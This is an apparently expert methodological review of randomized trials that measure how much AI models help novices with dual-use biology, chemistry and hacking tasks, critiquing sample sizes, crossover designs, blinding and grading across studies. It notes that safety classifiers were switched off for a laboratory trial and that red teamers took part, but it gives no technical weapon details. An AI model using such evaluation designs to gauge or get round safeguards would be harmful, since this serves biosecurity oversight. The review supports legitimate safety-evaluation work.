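*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also compares its novices with experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI scored higher on three of the four test sets for which expert scores were available. On a test about human pathogens, they averaged 0.413 and the experts 0.310. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 0.325 against 0.253.

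This result is impressive for novices with degrees in subjects such as film and English literature, but they had up to an hour and a half on each of these three tests, three to six times as long as the 15 to 30 minutes the experts had for each question.

Time alone cannot explain the AI group's scores, because the controls had the same hour and a half and averaged only 0.104 on the pathogen test and 0.051 on the virology test. But extra time may help someone with a chatbot, or an expert, much more than it helps a novice with a search engine. The AI group's scores on the pathogen test rose as people kept working, so its lead over the experts would probably have been smaller after half an hour.

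A fairer comparison would compare the AI group's first half-hourly answers with the experts' final ones. The novices would still have had slightly more time than some experts, but this would remove most of the imbalance. The 0.055 lead on the virology test is small enough that it might disappear.

The comparison also lacks a group of experts with AI, as the virology scores show:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
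|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Experts | 0.222 | Not tested |

The top row gives the novices' uplift, 0.226. The left column shows that expertise raised scores by at least 0.171 without AI, assuming that more time would not have lowered the experts' scores. The table does not give the experts' uplift. They would have gained about as much as the novices if they had scored 0.45 with AI, but much less if they had scored 0.30.

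An expert baseline helps readers interpret a model's score. A score of 0.277, for example, looks low on its own but is higher than the virologists' average of 0.222. How much the baseline tells readers depends on who the experts were and how hard they tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks developers to describe how they recruited the people in a human baseline, how they got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the AI's. It also criticises reports that claim a model is better than humans without defining the humans' level of expertise.

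### Who counts as a novice

Each trial draws the line in a different place:

| Trial | Minimum training | Maximum training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, students | One university biology course | Not specified |
| OpenAI, experts | PhD and professional laboratory experience | None |
| Benchmark trial, written tests | None in biology | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| Benchmark trial, coding and design | STEM background and Python programming | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
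| Laboratory trial | None in biology | Two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | One college course in a relevant life science | Biology major or minor still in progress |

The laboratory trial limited how much practical experience participants could have, but not how much they had studied. Half came from biological fields, so many probably knew the vocabulary even if they had rarely done laboratory work. Participants in the benchmark trial's written tests had much less background in biology, but there were only ten of them, and each answered many questions.

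Those ten people may not have been novices with AI. Some participants in the benchmark trial had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and the researchers describe some as expert red teamers, who test models for weaknesses. In the trial, 89.6% of people with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but people who test models for a living are a poor guide to how easily a beginner would manage. The 89.6% figure is also weaker evidence than it would be if those participants had explicitly reported having no difficulty.

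Gupta and colleagues explain their limits most fully. They invited more than 7,000 people to their study of four kinds of weapon, and over 2,000 registered. After checking registrants' backgrounds, the researchers obtained usable plans from 527 people, 139 of whom worked on biology. Courses in anatomy, nutrition or ecology did not count toward the biology minimum.

They excluded people with no relevant training, reasoning that such people could not act on a model's guidance and would face too many other obstacles. That may be true of a real attack, but a trial could test part of that assumption. In the benchmark trial, people with little background in biology made large gains on written questions. It is not known whether they could also have written a workable plan, and planning trials that exclude such people cannot test this.

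Gupta and colleagues excluded more highly trained people partly out of concern that their existing ability would be mistaken for uplift, "inflating the measured effect". That would be a problem in a study without a control group, but in a randomized trial existing ability raises the scores of both groups and so doesn't inflate the difference between them.

Including experts could lower the estimated gain from AI. Suppose novices score 3 without AI and 5 with it, while experts score 7 and 7.5. The novices gain 2 points, but the average gain in a trial with equal numbers of both would be 1.25. This is a good reason to report the two groups' results separately.

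The stronger argument for testing novices is that most AI companies' safety policies focus on whether a model would give dangerous abilities to people who lack them, which makes novices the relevant population. But a partly trained person may be much closer to succeeding than a beginner, so a smaller gain could matter more. A company that tests only novices will not learn how often that happens.

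### Measuring search skill

None of these trials reports a test of how well participants could search before they started. The laboratory trial's researchers came closest to a full profile of participants, measuring biology experience, reasoning, attitudes to AI, confidence and perfectionism, but not search skill. They recorded participants' searches during the trial and reported how many there were, but that count doesn't measure skill, because someone who makes 40 searches may never find a page that another person finds in one.

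Controls in the benchmark trial were asked afterwards how they had looked for information and how effective their methods felt. Their answers can help explain a result, but people who don't know what they missed are likely to overestimate how well they searched.

Testing everyone before assigning them to groups would be better. Participants could spend half an hour using an ordinary search engine to answer questions about something unfamiliar, such as the fishing regulations of a foreign country. Good questions would require them to find a reliable source, reject a misleading one and combine facts from two pages. The subject should not be biology, because White and colleagues found that knowledge of a field changes how people search in it. A short biology quiz, taken without the internet, could measure that knowledge separately. In a third test, participants could work with a chatbot that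 gets some answers wrong.

Search logs would show how people phrase their queries, which results they open and how quickly they abandon a bad lead. Researchers should collect these logs in a practice session before assigning participants to groups, because AI changes how people search once the trial begins. In both OpenAI's trial and the laboratory trial, people with AI relied less on ordinary web searching, so a count of their searches would reflect their access to AI as well as their search skill.

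Researchers could then use the scores to give each group a similar mix of search skill, as Gupta and colleagues tried to do with AI experience. One way is stratified randomization, which means sorting people into similar sets, such as strong and weak searchers, and randomizing within each set. The laboratory trial stratified only by preference for morning or afternoon sessions, to ensure enough laboratory space. By chance, 15 people in its AI group had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 7 controls. That imbalance was not statistically significant, but stratifying by education would have largely prevented it.

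A pre-test also makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can adjust for differences that existed before the trial. If pre-test scores correlate at 0.5 with final scores, adjusting for them removes about a quarter of the variation within groups. The trial would then need about a quarter fewer participants to estimate AI's overall effect with the same precision. Finding out whether strong searchers gain less from AI would still take a much larger trial.

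Controls' familiarity with their sources matters too. In a University of Oxford trial, about 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios, and the controls could use whatever sources they normally would at home. People with chatbots were no better than the controls at identifying the conditions, although the models usually named a relevant one when researchers tested them without users. Most adults have looked up a symptom before and have some idea of which websites to trust. Few novices have a usual source for virology, so telling them to search as they normally would helps them less.

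To test how much of the AI advantage comes from the controls' poor searching, researchers could teach a random half of them to search scientific literature before the tasks begin. If a few hours of lessons raised their scores by half as much as AI did, a librarian could also provide a large part of the measured uplift. If the lessons made no difference, the controls' main problem would probably be understanding what they found.

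## Teams, individuals and crossover designs

People on a team can make up for one another's gaps, so a weak searcher may do much better when working with a strong one. This changes how much AI can add. Teams also change how much evidence a trial produces, because a team that writes one plan gets one score, however many people worked on it.

### What counts as one observation

When researchers assign whole teams to work with or without AI, the unit of analysis is the team. RAND's main comparison had 36 people in 12 teams, so it had 12 observations. Scoring each member separately would not have produced 36 independent observations, because teammates read the same papers and settle on the same ideas.

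Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If each team has m members, and r is the correlation between teammates' scores, then:

**effective sample size = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

For 36 people in teams of three, the effective sample size is 36 if the correlation between teammates' results (r) is 0, 18 if r is 0.5 and 12 if r is 1. Teammates who hand in one joint plan have, in effect, a correlation of 1.

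Joint plans may at least vary less than individual ones. If a team's score were the average of what its three members would have scored alone, high and low scores would partly cancel out, and 12 teams would give as precise an estimate as 36 individuals. If each team did as well as its best member, the trial would need about 1.7 times as many people as a trial of individuals for the same precision (assuming individual scores follow a bell curve). If team scores varied as much as individual ones, it would need three times as many.

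RAND's team scores varied a lot, and Mouton and colleagues suggested using more teams or standardizing the teams' skills. Standardizing is cheaper than adding teams, but the result would then apply mainly to teams with that mix of skills.

Assigning individuals doesn't help much if there are very few. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a planning trial that compared novices using Reflection's Beam model with novices using another model, Kimi K3. Nine of the 10 people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the 10 with Kimi, so the difference between the two averages depended on the scores of just three people.

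### Why use teams at all

The main argument for teams is realism. The attackers in RAND's scenarios were groups, and the members of a real group would divide the work and check one another's ideas. The Los Alamos pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, kept its ten participants apart because its researchers had lone attackers in mind. This also stopped participants from copying each other. The researchers thought that groups needed studying too, and that the choice between teams and individuals should depend on the kind of attacker a study is about.

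Results for individuals don't carry over to teams in any simple way. Suppose a team completes a step if at least one of its three members could do it alone, and that members succeed or fail independently:

| | Alone, without AI | Alone, with AI | Uplift | Team, without AI | Team, with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard step | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 49% | 88% | 39 points |
| Easier step | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 94% | 99% | 6 points |

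Working in a team increases the uplift on the hard step, because only one of the three members needs to succeed with AI. Teams can nearly always complete the easier step without AI, so AI can add little there.

The figures for teams with AI are probably too optimistic, since three people asking the same model may all get the same wrong answer. But a teammate may notice an error that the person at the keyboard has missed. Researchers could measure which effect is larger by having some people work alone and others in teams, both with and without AI.

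### Meta's two-person teams

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta gave each pair of participants six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet. The others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on a preloaded collection of hundreds of scientific papers.

Meta paired people of similar skill, so both members of a pair had either no formal training or some training and practical experience. This was sensible because it kept a trained person from making up for an untrained partner's lack of skill, and it let Meta compare the two skill levels. RAND had instead wanted a biologist on every main team.

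Experts scored the plans on four stages of the attack, discussed their scores in a Delphi process like RAND's, and combined them into one overall score. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for either the chemical or the biological scenarios.

It is hard to tell how large an effect this result rules out. Meta says a preliminary study with a power analysis ensured that the sample was large enough, but its account of the trial gives neither the number of teams nor the size of effect the trial could detect. If the power analysis treated each person, rather than each pair, as one observation, it assumed twice as many observations as the trial had. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since it concerns models from 2024.

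### The same person with and without AI

A trial can also test each person in both conditions. In this crossover design, everyone serves as their own control, so a participant who is unusually good at biology raises the scores for both conditions without distorting the difference between them.

This can save a lot of recruiting. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores in the two sessions. For the same precision:

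**people needed in a crossover = people needed in a two-group trial × (1 − ρ) ÷ 2**

If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover with 25 people is as precise as a trial that splits 100 people into two groups. Part of this reduction in sample size comes from having each person work twice.

The drawback is that people remember what they did in the first session. This effect, called carry-over, is a particular problem when everyone works in the same order. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 with 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts. All of them first spent an hour on a hacking exercise with only the internet, then an hour on a different exercise of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model.

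The novices completed 22% more phases of the exercise in the second hour, and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither change was statistically significant. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have applied what they learned in the first hour, and that some may have felt rushed if the second hour ran into their scheduled meetings. Even a significant gain would have been hard to attribute to the model, because nobody did a second exercise without it.

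Randomizing the order solves part of the problem. Suppose that AI adds 2 points and practice adds 1:

| Order | First session | Second session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, then AI | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| AI, then internet | 6 | 5 | −1 |

Half the difference between the two changes is 2 points, the true effect of AI. Taking the difference removes the effect of practice, because practice raises the second score by the same amount in both orders.

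Now suppose that the people who start with AI also learn some biology from it, which adds another point to their internet-only score. Their second score becomes 6 and their change becomes 0, so the estimate falls to 1.5 points. In a drug trial, doctors can often wait for the first drug to leave the body before starting the next. Researchers can't remove what people have learned, so a crossover suits short, unrelated questions better than a long planning task.

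### Ten people and 394 answers

The benchmark trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used questions of this kind. Its ten non-STEM participants alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 participants, who did the longer coding and design tasks, each worked in only one condition.

Alternating between AI and internet-only questions is much better than doing all the internet-only work first, because gradual improvement over two months affects both conditions almost equally. Some knowledge may still have carried over from the AI questions to the internet-only ones, but it can't have helped much on the Virology Capabilities Test, where people still scored close to zero without AI.

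However, the order followed a fixed rule, so participants could tell which condition came next. They chose their own tasks from a spreadsheet and were told to work on whichever test had the fewest completed tasks. They could still have saved an unappealing question for a turn with AI. There is no sign that anyone did, but randomizing the order and revealing the condition only after a participant had picked a question would have prevented this.

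The larger problem is that the trial had only ten participants. The numbers of tasks and participants per task imply about 394 answers, or 39 per person, across six of the trial's eight test sets. If one participant was especially good at using chatbots, that skill affected about 20 answers. Asking that person more questions would have measured their own gain more precisely, but not anyone else's.

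Suppose the gain from AI varies between people with a standard deviation of G, and a person's single answers vary around their own average with a standard deviation of E. If n people each answer k questions, half of them with AI, then:

**standard error of the average gain = √(G²/n + 4E²/(n × k))**

Adding questions shrinks only the second term. In an invented example, G is 0.15 and E is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten people and 39 answers each, the standard error is 0.062. Doubling the number of questions reduces it to 0.055, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 0.044. An analyst who treated all the answers as independent and ignored G would report 0.041, about a third too small.

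Statistical models can allow for this by including a term for each participant and another for how much that participant gains from AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes such models for its analysis of what participants wrote, but doesn't make clear whether the confidence interval around its main result, a roughly fourfold improvement, comes from the same method. The improvement was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but it is much less certain how well the result represents novices in general.

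### Amazon's three groups

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues combined separate groups with a crossover. It had 527 participants (although the printed group sizes add up to 531), who worked individually on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. For biology, the groups were:

| Group | People | Day one, six hours | Day two, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Plan without AI | Revise the same plan with AI |
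| Control only | 45 | Plan without AI | Did not return |
| AI only | 49 | Plan with AI | Did not return |

The AI was an unreleased model. People without it had a search engine "instead", and the paper doesn't make clear whether those with the model could also search the web. If they couldn't, the study may have underestimated how much AI adds to internet access.

One of the design's two estimates is the effect of AI on creating a plan, which the paper calls generative uplift. To estimate it, the researchers compared the AI-only group (49 people in biology) with everyone who had planned without AI on day one (90 people). Including the crossover group's first plans as controls made the standard error about 14% smaller than using the control-only group alone would have.

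This works as long as the crossover group planned normally on day one. People who knew they would return might have left some work for later. Comparing their first plans with those of the control-only group would show whether this happened.

The second estimate, revisionist uplift, is the difference between the crossover group's plans before and after revision. Experts scored each stage of every plan for accuracy, completeness, likelihood of success and other measures. Uplift counted as material only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range. The gain had to meet both conditions when participants created plans and when they revised them.

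No measure met this standard in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four areas. However, experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology work as equivalent to expert-level instruction.

The study would report "no material uplift" if a model improved new plans by 15% of the scale and revised plans by 5%, even though an attacker starting from nothing would gain the full 15%. Gupta and colleagues wanted both comparisons to agree so they could be more confident that a gain was real. But they found that the two could differ, with significant changes in opposite directions in at least one area. If creating and revising plans are different skills, it makes little sense to ignore a large gain in one because the other didn't improve.

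The two comparisons are not fully independent either, because both use the crossover group's day-one scores. If those scores happened to be unusually low, AI would look more helpful both for creating plans and for revising them.

### What a fourth group would fix

The Amazon study's revision estimate combines the effect of giving the crossover group the model with the effects of four more hours, a night to think and a fresh look at its own mistakes. Nobody in the study revised a plan on day two without AI.

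The Los Alamos pilot suggests that people can improve a lot on a second attempt without AI. One of its five internet-only participants completed the laboratory task on the first attempt, and three had done so by the end of the second. An expert briefly guided them between attempts, so the improvement wasn't all due to practice.

A fourth group that worked with only the internet on both days would let researchers subtract the effect of the second day:

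**effect of AI on revising = improvement with AI − improvement without AI**

If plans improved from 4.0 to 5.2 with AI and from 4.0 to 4.9 without it, AI would account for 0.3 points. Under Amazon's design, the full 1.2 points would count as the model's effect.

The missing control group matters less for the biology result than for some of the others. Extra time would normally make AI look more helpful than it is, and the biology plans still fell short of the threshold. However, if tired or bored participants did worse on day two, that would have hidden some of the model's benefit. In the chemical scenarios, the study found that the operational side of revised plans improved, but four more hours of work could have produced that improvement without the model.

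Amazon could have fixed this without new recruits by bringing back its control-only group, 178 people across the four areas, for another four hours with a search engine. That would have added about 18% to the total time participants spent planning and given the experts about 25% more plans to score. It would have been even better to bring both groups back and wait until the morning of day two to decide at random who got the model, so that the assignment couldn't affect how anyone planned on day one.

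Subtracting one group's improvement from another's makes the estimate noisier, but the extra noise is worth accepting because one group's improvement alone doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

The table compares these designs:

| Design | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, each with or without AI | Effect of AI on people working alone | Differences in ability add noise, so it needs many people |
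| Teams, each with or without AI | Effect of AI on groups | Each team is one observation, and one strong member can change its score |
| Same people, internet first and AI second | Change between sessions | Mixes the effect of AI with practice and extra time |
| Same people, in random order | Average effect of AI on the same people | What people learn from AI stays with them |
| A few people alternating over many questions | Effect of AI on those people | Says little about anyone else |
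| Amazon's three groups | Effect on creating a plan, and change after a second day with AI | Nobody revised without AI |
| Amazon's groups plus a second day without AI | Separate effects on creating and revising | Costs more, and the revision estimate is less precise |

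## Blinding of participants, staff and graders

Participants can see whether they have a chatbot. A drug trial can give its control group a dummy pill, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the report on the benchmark trial, notes that no placebo exists for a language model. Researchers can still hide each participant's group from the people who run the trial, score the work and analyse the results.

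### What participants believe about AI

Participants who know which group they are in can work differently as a result. Controls may lose motivation when they learn that others have AI, which makes the measured uplift too large. They may also try harder to show that they can manage without AI, which makes the measured uplift too small. People in the AI group may persist for longer because they expect to succeed, or they may relax and trust the model.

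Some of the effect of participants knowing their group belongs in the estimate, because a person who gets a chatbot outside a trial may also gain confidence from it and attempt more. But the disappointment of control participants doesn't belong there. It comes from joining a trial about AI and being assigned to the group without it, which doesn't happen to someone using a search engine at home.

Some trial procedures may make the controls' disappointment worse. For example, everyone in OpenAI's trial and the laboratory trial had lessons in using AI, which also showed the controls what they were missing. In the benchmark trial, the suggested topics for controls' notes after each task included obstacles they suspected an LLM might have helped them overcome. The ten people who alternated between conditions would each have seen that suggestion about 20 times. Asking once, at the end, would have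 avoided the repeated reminders.

The best evidence on participants' beliefs comes from the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In weeks 2 and 8, the researchers asked participants about AI's effect on their chances of success, their speed and the number of attempts they would need. Between those weeks, the controls' belief that AI would have helped them rose significantly, while the AI group's belief that it was helping them fell. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a chart.

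The AI group had spent weeks finding out what the models got wrong, while the controls had spent them on failed experiments that they could imagine a chatbot preventing. Neither group could see how the other was doing, so neither could compare results with and without AI, as the trial was designed to do.

Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the researchers think the AI group lost faith because of the models' limitations rather than because the tasks were hard. That is plausible, but a useful model could also have disappointed people who began with very high hopes. The first survey came after the laboratory work had started, so it can't show what participants expected on the first day.

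There is little sign that the controls gave up. On a standard workload questionnaire, their average effort rating fell from 5.7 in week 1 to 5.4 in week 8, while the AI group's fell from 5.7 to 5.1. Average frustration fell from 5.1 to 4.5 among the controls and from 5.1 to 4.1 in the AI group. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 2. People who had already left gave no ratings in week 8, but the two groups dropped out at similar rates.

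Discouragement among controls would have made AI look more helpful, so it can't explain why the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome. Controls who tried harder could have hidden a benefit from AI, and their slightly higher effort ratings at the end weakly support that explanation.

Researchers could ask all participants, before assignment, how much they expect AI to help. If the controls with the highest expectations then did unusually badly, disappointment would be a likely cause. Promising the controls access to the models after the trial might also reduce their disappointment.

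### How the laboratory trial hid the groups from staff

Staff who know the groups can influence the results without meaning to, for example by encouraging one person more than another or by giving a borderline sample a second look. The laboratory trial took unusual care to prevent this:

1. An independent statistician assigned the participants, using random numbers that a US government service publishes at fixed times. The researchers had registered in advance which times they would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until it produced a convenient split.
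2. The statistician uploaded the list of assignments directly to the study database, which concealed it from the staff.
3. Each participant had two identities: a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf" for daily activities and a secret code for handing in samples. A staff member who knew that Wise Wolf worked in the AI group's room still couldn't tell which samples were Wise Wolf's.
4. Two couriers, who did know the groups, collected the samples. They had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data.
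5. The researchers mixed samples from both groups and assessed them in batches, so the time of arrival gave no clue to where a sample came from.
6. The researchers wrote both the analysis plan and the computer code for it before they learned who had been in which group.

A separate three-person committee, also blinded, decided which participants had attended enough sessions to be included in a secondary analysis.

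The last step on the list mattered because the researchers changed two parts of their plan, both while still blinded. After the study ended, they lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They also replaced their statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. If they had known who was in which group, they could have chosen the pass mark or test that gave the result they preferred, and readers would have had to trust that they hadn't.

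The procedure doesn't protect the analyses that were not in the plan, including one that pooled all five tasks. It also doesn't fully protect the measure of how far people progressed through each task, which partly relied on participants' own reports that they had started. Participants knew their group, so someone who expected AI to help might have been quicker to report a start.

Neither of the other large trials describes staff blinding this thorough. In OpenAI's study, a proctor watched the experts' screens, so could presumably see who was using GPT-4. In the benchmark trial, the staff who collected the data did not have most of the answers and saw no results until the end. This kept them from hinting at a correct answer, but it didn't hide who had AI.

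### When the writing reveals the group

AI use is harder to hide in written work than in a tube of cells, which looks the same whether or not a chatbot helped to grow it. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, responses written with AI were about 38 words longer after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 24 to 51). The unadjusted averages were about 92 words with AI and 41 without. The share of responses with step-by-step lists was 22 percentage points higher with AI. Responses written with AI also used more connecting words, such as "therefore", and were slightly less clear. The researchers concluded that many of them probably contained text written by a model.

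Style could not have affected that trial's scores much, because most of its tasks were multiple choice. The problem is more serious in trials that grade essays or plans, and it takes two forms.

Graders may recognise AI writing even after names and group labels are removed. A grader who thinks chatbots are unreliable may then look harder for mistakes, while one who is impressed by them may give a vague passage the benefit of the doubt.

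The other problem is that graders can only score what people write down, even when they don't know which group an answer came from. Suppose a marking scheme gives one point for each of ten details, and two people find the same eight. The one using a search engine writes down five, and the one using a chatbot pastes in all eight. The grader correctly awards 5 and 8 points, so the trial records an uplift of 3 points even though both people found the same information.

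OpenAI suspected that something like this had raised its completeness scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" without improving the ability a trial is meant to measure.

Whether the three extra points are a mistake depends on who will use the answer. Missing details matter if somebody else has to follow the plan, but a writer who carries it out can still use details they knew and didn't write down. OpenAI's completeness scores can't distinguish details the writer didn't know from details they left out, so the gains it found are hard to interpret as gains in knowledge.

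Using AI to grade the answers may not help. The benchmark trial's paper cites research in which GPT-4 preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. OpenAI used a model to check its marks, but its point-by-point marking scheme should have limited any such preference.

Blinding can also make AI graders' mistakes harder to catch. In the benchmark trial, language models blinded to the groups labelled what participants wrote. They applied the label "LLM refusal" at least once to 22% of control participants, who were not supposed to have an LLM. Either the labelling was unreliable or some controls had used AI. A grader who knew the groups would have had reason to question those labels.

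### Grading at OpenAI, Amazon and RAND

The three main studies of written work handled grading differently:

| Study | Did graders know who had AI? | Who graded | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | One expert, with checks by a second expert and a model | Not described |
| Amazon | No | Two technical and two operational experts per plan | Extra experts joined when scores were far apart |
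| RAND | Not stated | Four biology and four security experts | Discussion, then final scores |

Amazon's arrangement is the strongest of the three. Gupta and colleagues had experts score each plan independently, and brought in another expert when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 points on a percentage scale. They then averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of one grader's bias about AI prose but not of a bias that all the graders share. At OpenAI, the second expert confirmed the first one's marks, which is a weaker check than scoring the answers independently.

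In the Amazon design, the crossover group handed in each plan twice, first without AI and then revised with it. An expert who saw both versions could easily tell which was the revision, and so which had involved the model. Sending the two versions to different experts avoids this problem.

Fuller writing would normally favour the AI group, so it can't explain why Amazon found no material uplift in biology. But it could have contributed to the uplift in the radiological area, where the gains from creating a plan with AI were in the technical scores, which include completeness.

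Mouton and colleagues don't say whether RAND's experts knew which teams had AI, either in describing the scoring or in their endnote about the experts, so readers can't assume that the grading was blind. The experts also held a discussion between their first and final scores, so one who recognised a chatbot's style could have told the rest.

The direction of any bias is unclear. An expert worried about AI might have seen more danger in an AI team's plan, while one sceptical of AI might have seen more errors. Blinding is most doubtful for the plan from the team of skilled AI users, which got the highest score in the study. Its graders scored it late and separately, so they may well have realised that it came from a special team.

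### Making written work harder to identify

A standard answer format is the easiest remedy. Everyone could fill in the same form, with a word limit for each box and an instruction to write down every relevant detail they found. This would remove most differences in layout and some in length. But participants also learn from the form what a good answer contains. A box marked "equipment" prompts someone in the control group to look up equipment, which a chatbot might have suggested unprompted. A very detailed form could therefore hide part of the real uplift.

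Multiple-choice answers have no writing style for a grader to recognise, which is one reason to trust the benchmark trial's large gains. But they can't test whether someone can produce a plan without being shown the options.

Researchers could also have an editor rewrite every answer in the same plain style before grading. The editor must not know which group each answer came from, and must leave errors and gaps as they are. A language model could do this quickly, but it might fill in a missing step or correct a wrong figure, which would help the weaker answers most. Researchers could check for this by having experts grade a sample of answers in both their original and rewritten forms. Rewriting also can't recover details that participants found but left out of their answers. Researchers could look for those by questioning participants after the task or reading their notes.

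Asking graders to guess each answer's group shows whether the blinding worked. With 100 answers, half from each group, a grader with no clues would get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time. A grader who got 80 right would clearly have noticed clues in the answers or elsewhere.

If AI improves the answers, though, a grader who assumes that all the good ones came from the AI group will guess participants' groups better than chance, even without noticing any difference in style. Researchers should therefore ask graders to explain each guess, and check whether the guesses still beat chance among answers with the same score.

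Graders may correctly guess which participants had AI without letting the guess affect their marks. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving the same answers to two sets of graders and randomly labelling each answer as written with or without access to AI. If answers scored half a point higher when labelled as written with access, that half point would estimate the graders' bias. The researchers would have to tell the graders afterwards that some labels were false, and keep these scores out of the main results.

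Physical outcomes avoid most of these problems. In the laboratory trial, instruments supplied most of the measurements and staff checked results that participants had worked out themselves, so a long, confident explanation could not make a failed sample pass. Morale can still affect laboratory trials, because a discouraged control participant may stop repeating an experiment that would have worked on the next attempt.

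## Trials in a working laboratory

Someone who has found and understood the right information has nearly finished a written task, but in a laboratory they still have to use unfamiliar equipment and keep cells alive. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by watching someone and practising.

Video helps the controls more in a laboratory trial than in a written one, because they can watch a technician perform a technique, pause and copy it, while a chatbot mostly describes it in text. Both groups also learn from failed experiments, since people whose cells have died know to try something else. In a written trial, they may never learn that their plan was flawed. A chatbot may help a beginner work out why the cells died, if the beginner notices and reports the relevant details.

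### Two small pilots

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to improve the results. The more useful finding was that beginners with internet access could do the work at all, which Anthropic took as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested, at least for simple procedures.

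The Los Alamos pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, used a harder task, a common procedure with bacteria that takes about three days. Its ten participants worked at the laboratory but had no experience with this kind of work. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

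After two attempts, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The total for the controls is unclear, because the paper gives it as three but also reports that only one more control succeeded on the second attempt, which would make it two.

Experts offered help to anyone who got stuck, including help with wording prompts for participants who had AI. This let the researchers see more of the procedure, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. Control participants who can get hints from an expert have less need of a chatbot, and novices may get more out of the model when an expert improves their prompts than when they work alone.

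The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio, expecting beginners to prefer it. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on its text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve these problems, but some users said its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

Based on this experience, the researchers recommended choosing a task that few or no control participants can complete, and dividing it into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous part. The much larger laboratory trial of summer 2025 had very difficult tasks, but participants had to pass some of them before attempting others.

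### Eight weeks with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the 2025 trial to test whether novices could turn such answers into working experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the full results.

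The trial's 39 sessions took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on the survey of biology experience. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and two charities paid for the trial. The Forum and one of the charities each had a seat on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

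Participants had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, after which they could work on growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which the researchers called the core sequence. Together these tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials.

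The researchers told participants what result each task required but gave them no protocol, no definitions and no training beyond safety and the earlier lesson in using AI. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but its inventory included irrelevant items. Finding a method and working out which items it needed were part of the test. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

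The AI group could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with safety classifiers (separate filters that block hazardous exchanges) switched off. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the text, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. The result therefore applies to a mixture of mid-2025 models rather than to any one of them.

### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The rates for each task, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, were as follows:

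| Task | Internet only | AI group | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |
| Whole core sequence | 7% | 5% | 0.759 |

The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, so the p-values are highest where the AI group did worse than the controls. The counts for the core sequence are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

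The main result depended heavily on a handful of able participants and on DNA assembly, the only task on which the AI group did worse. Nine controls produced the virus, and five of them also assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, one or two would have done both. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also assembled the DNA.

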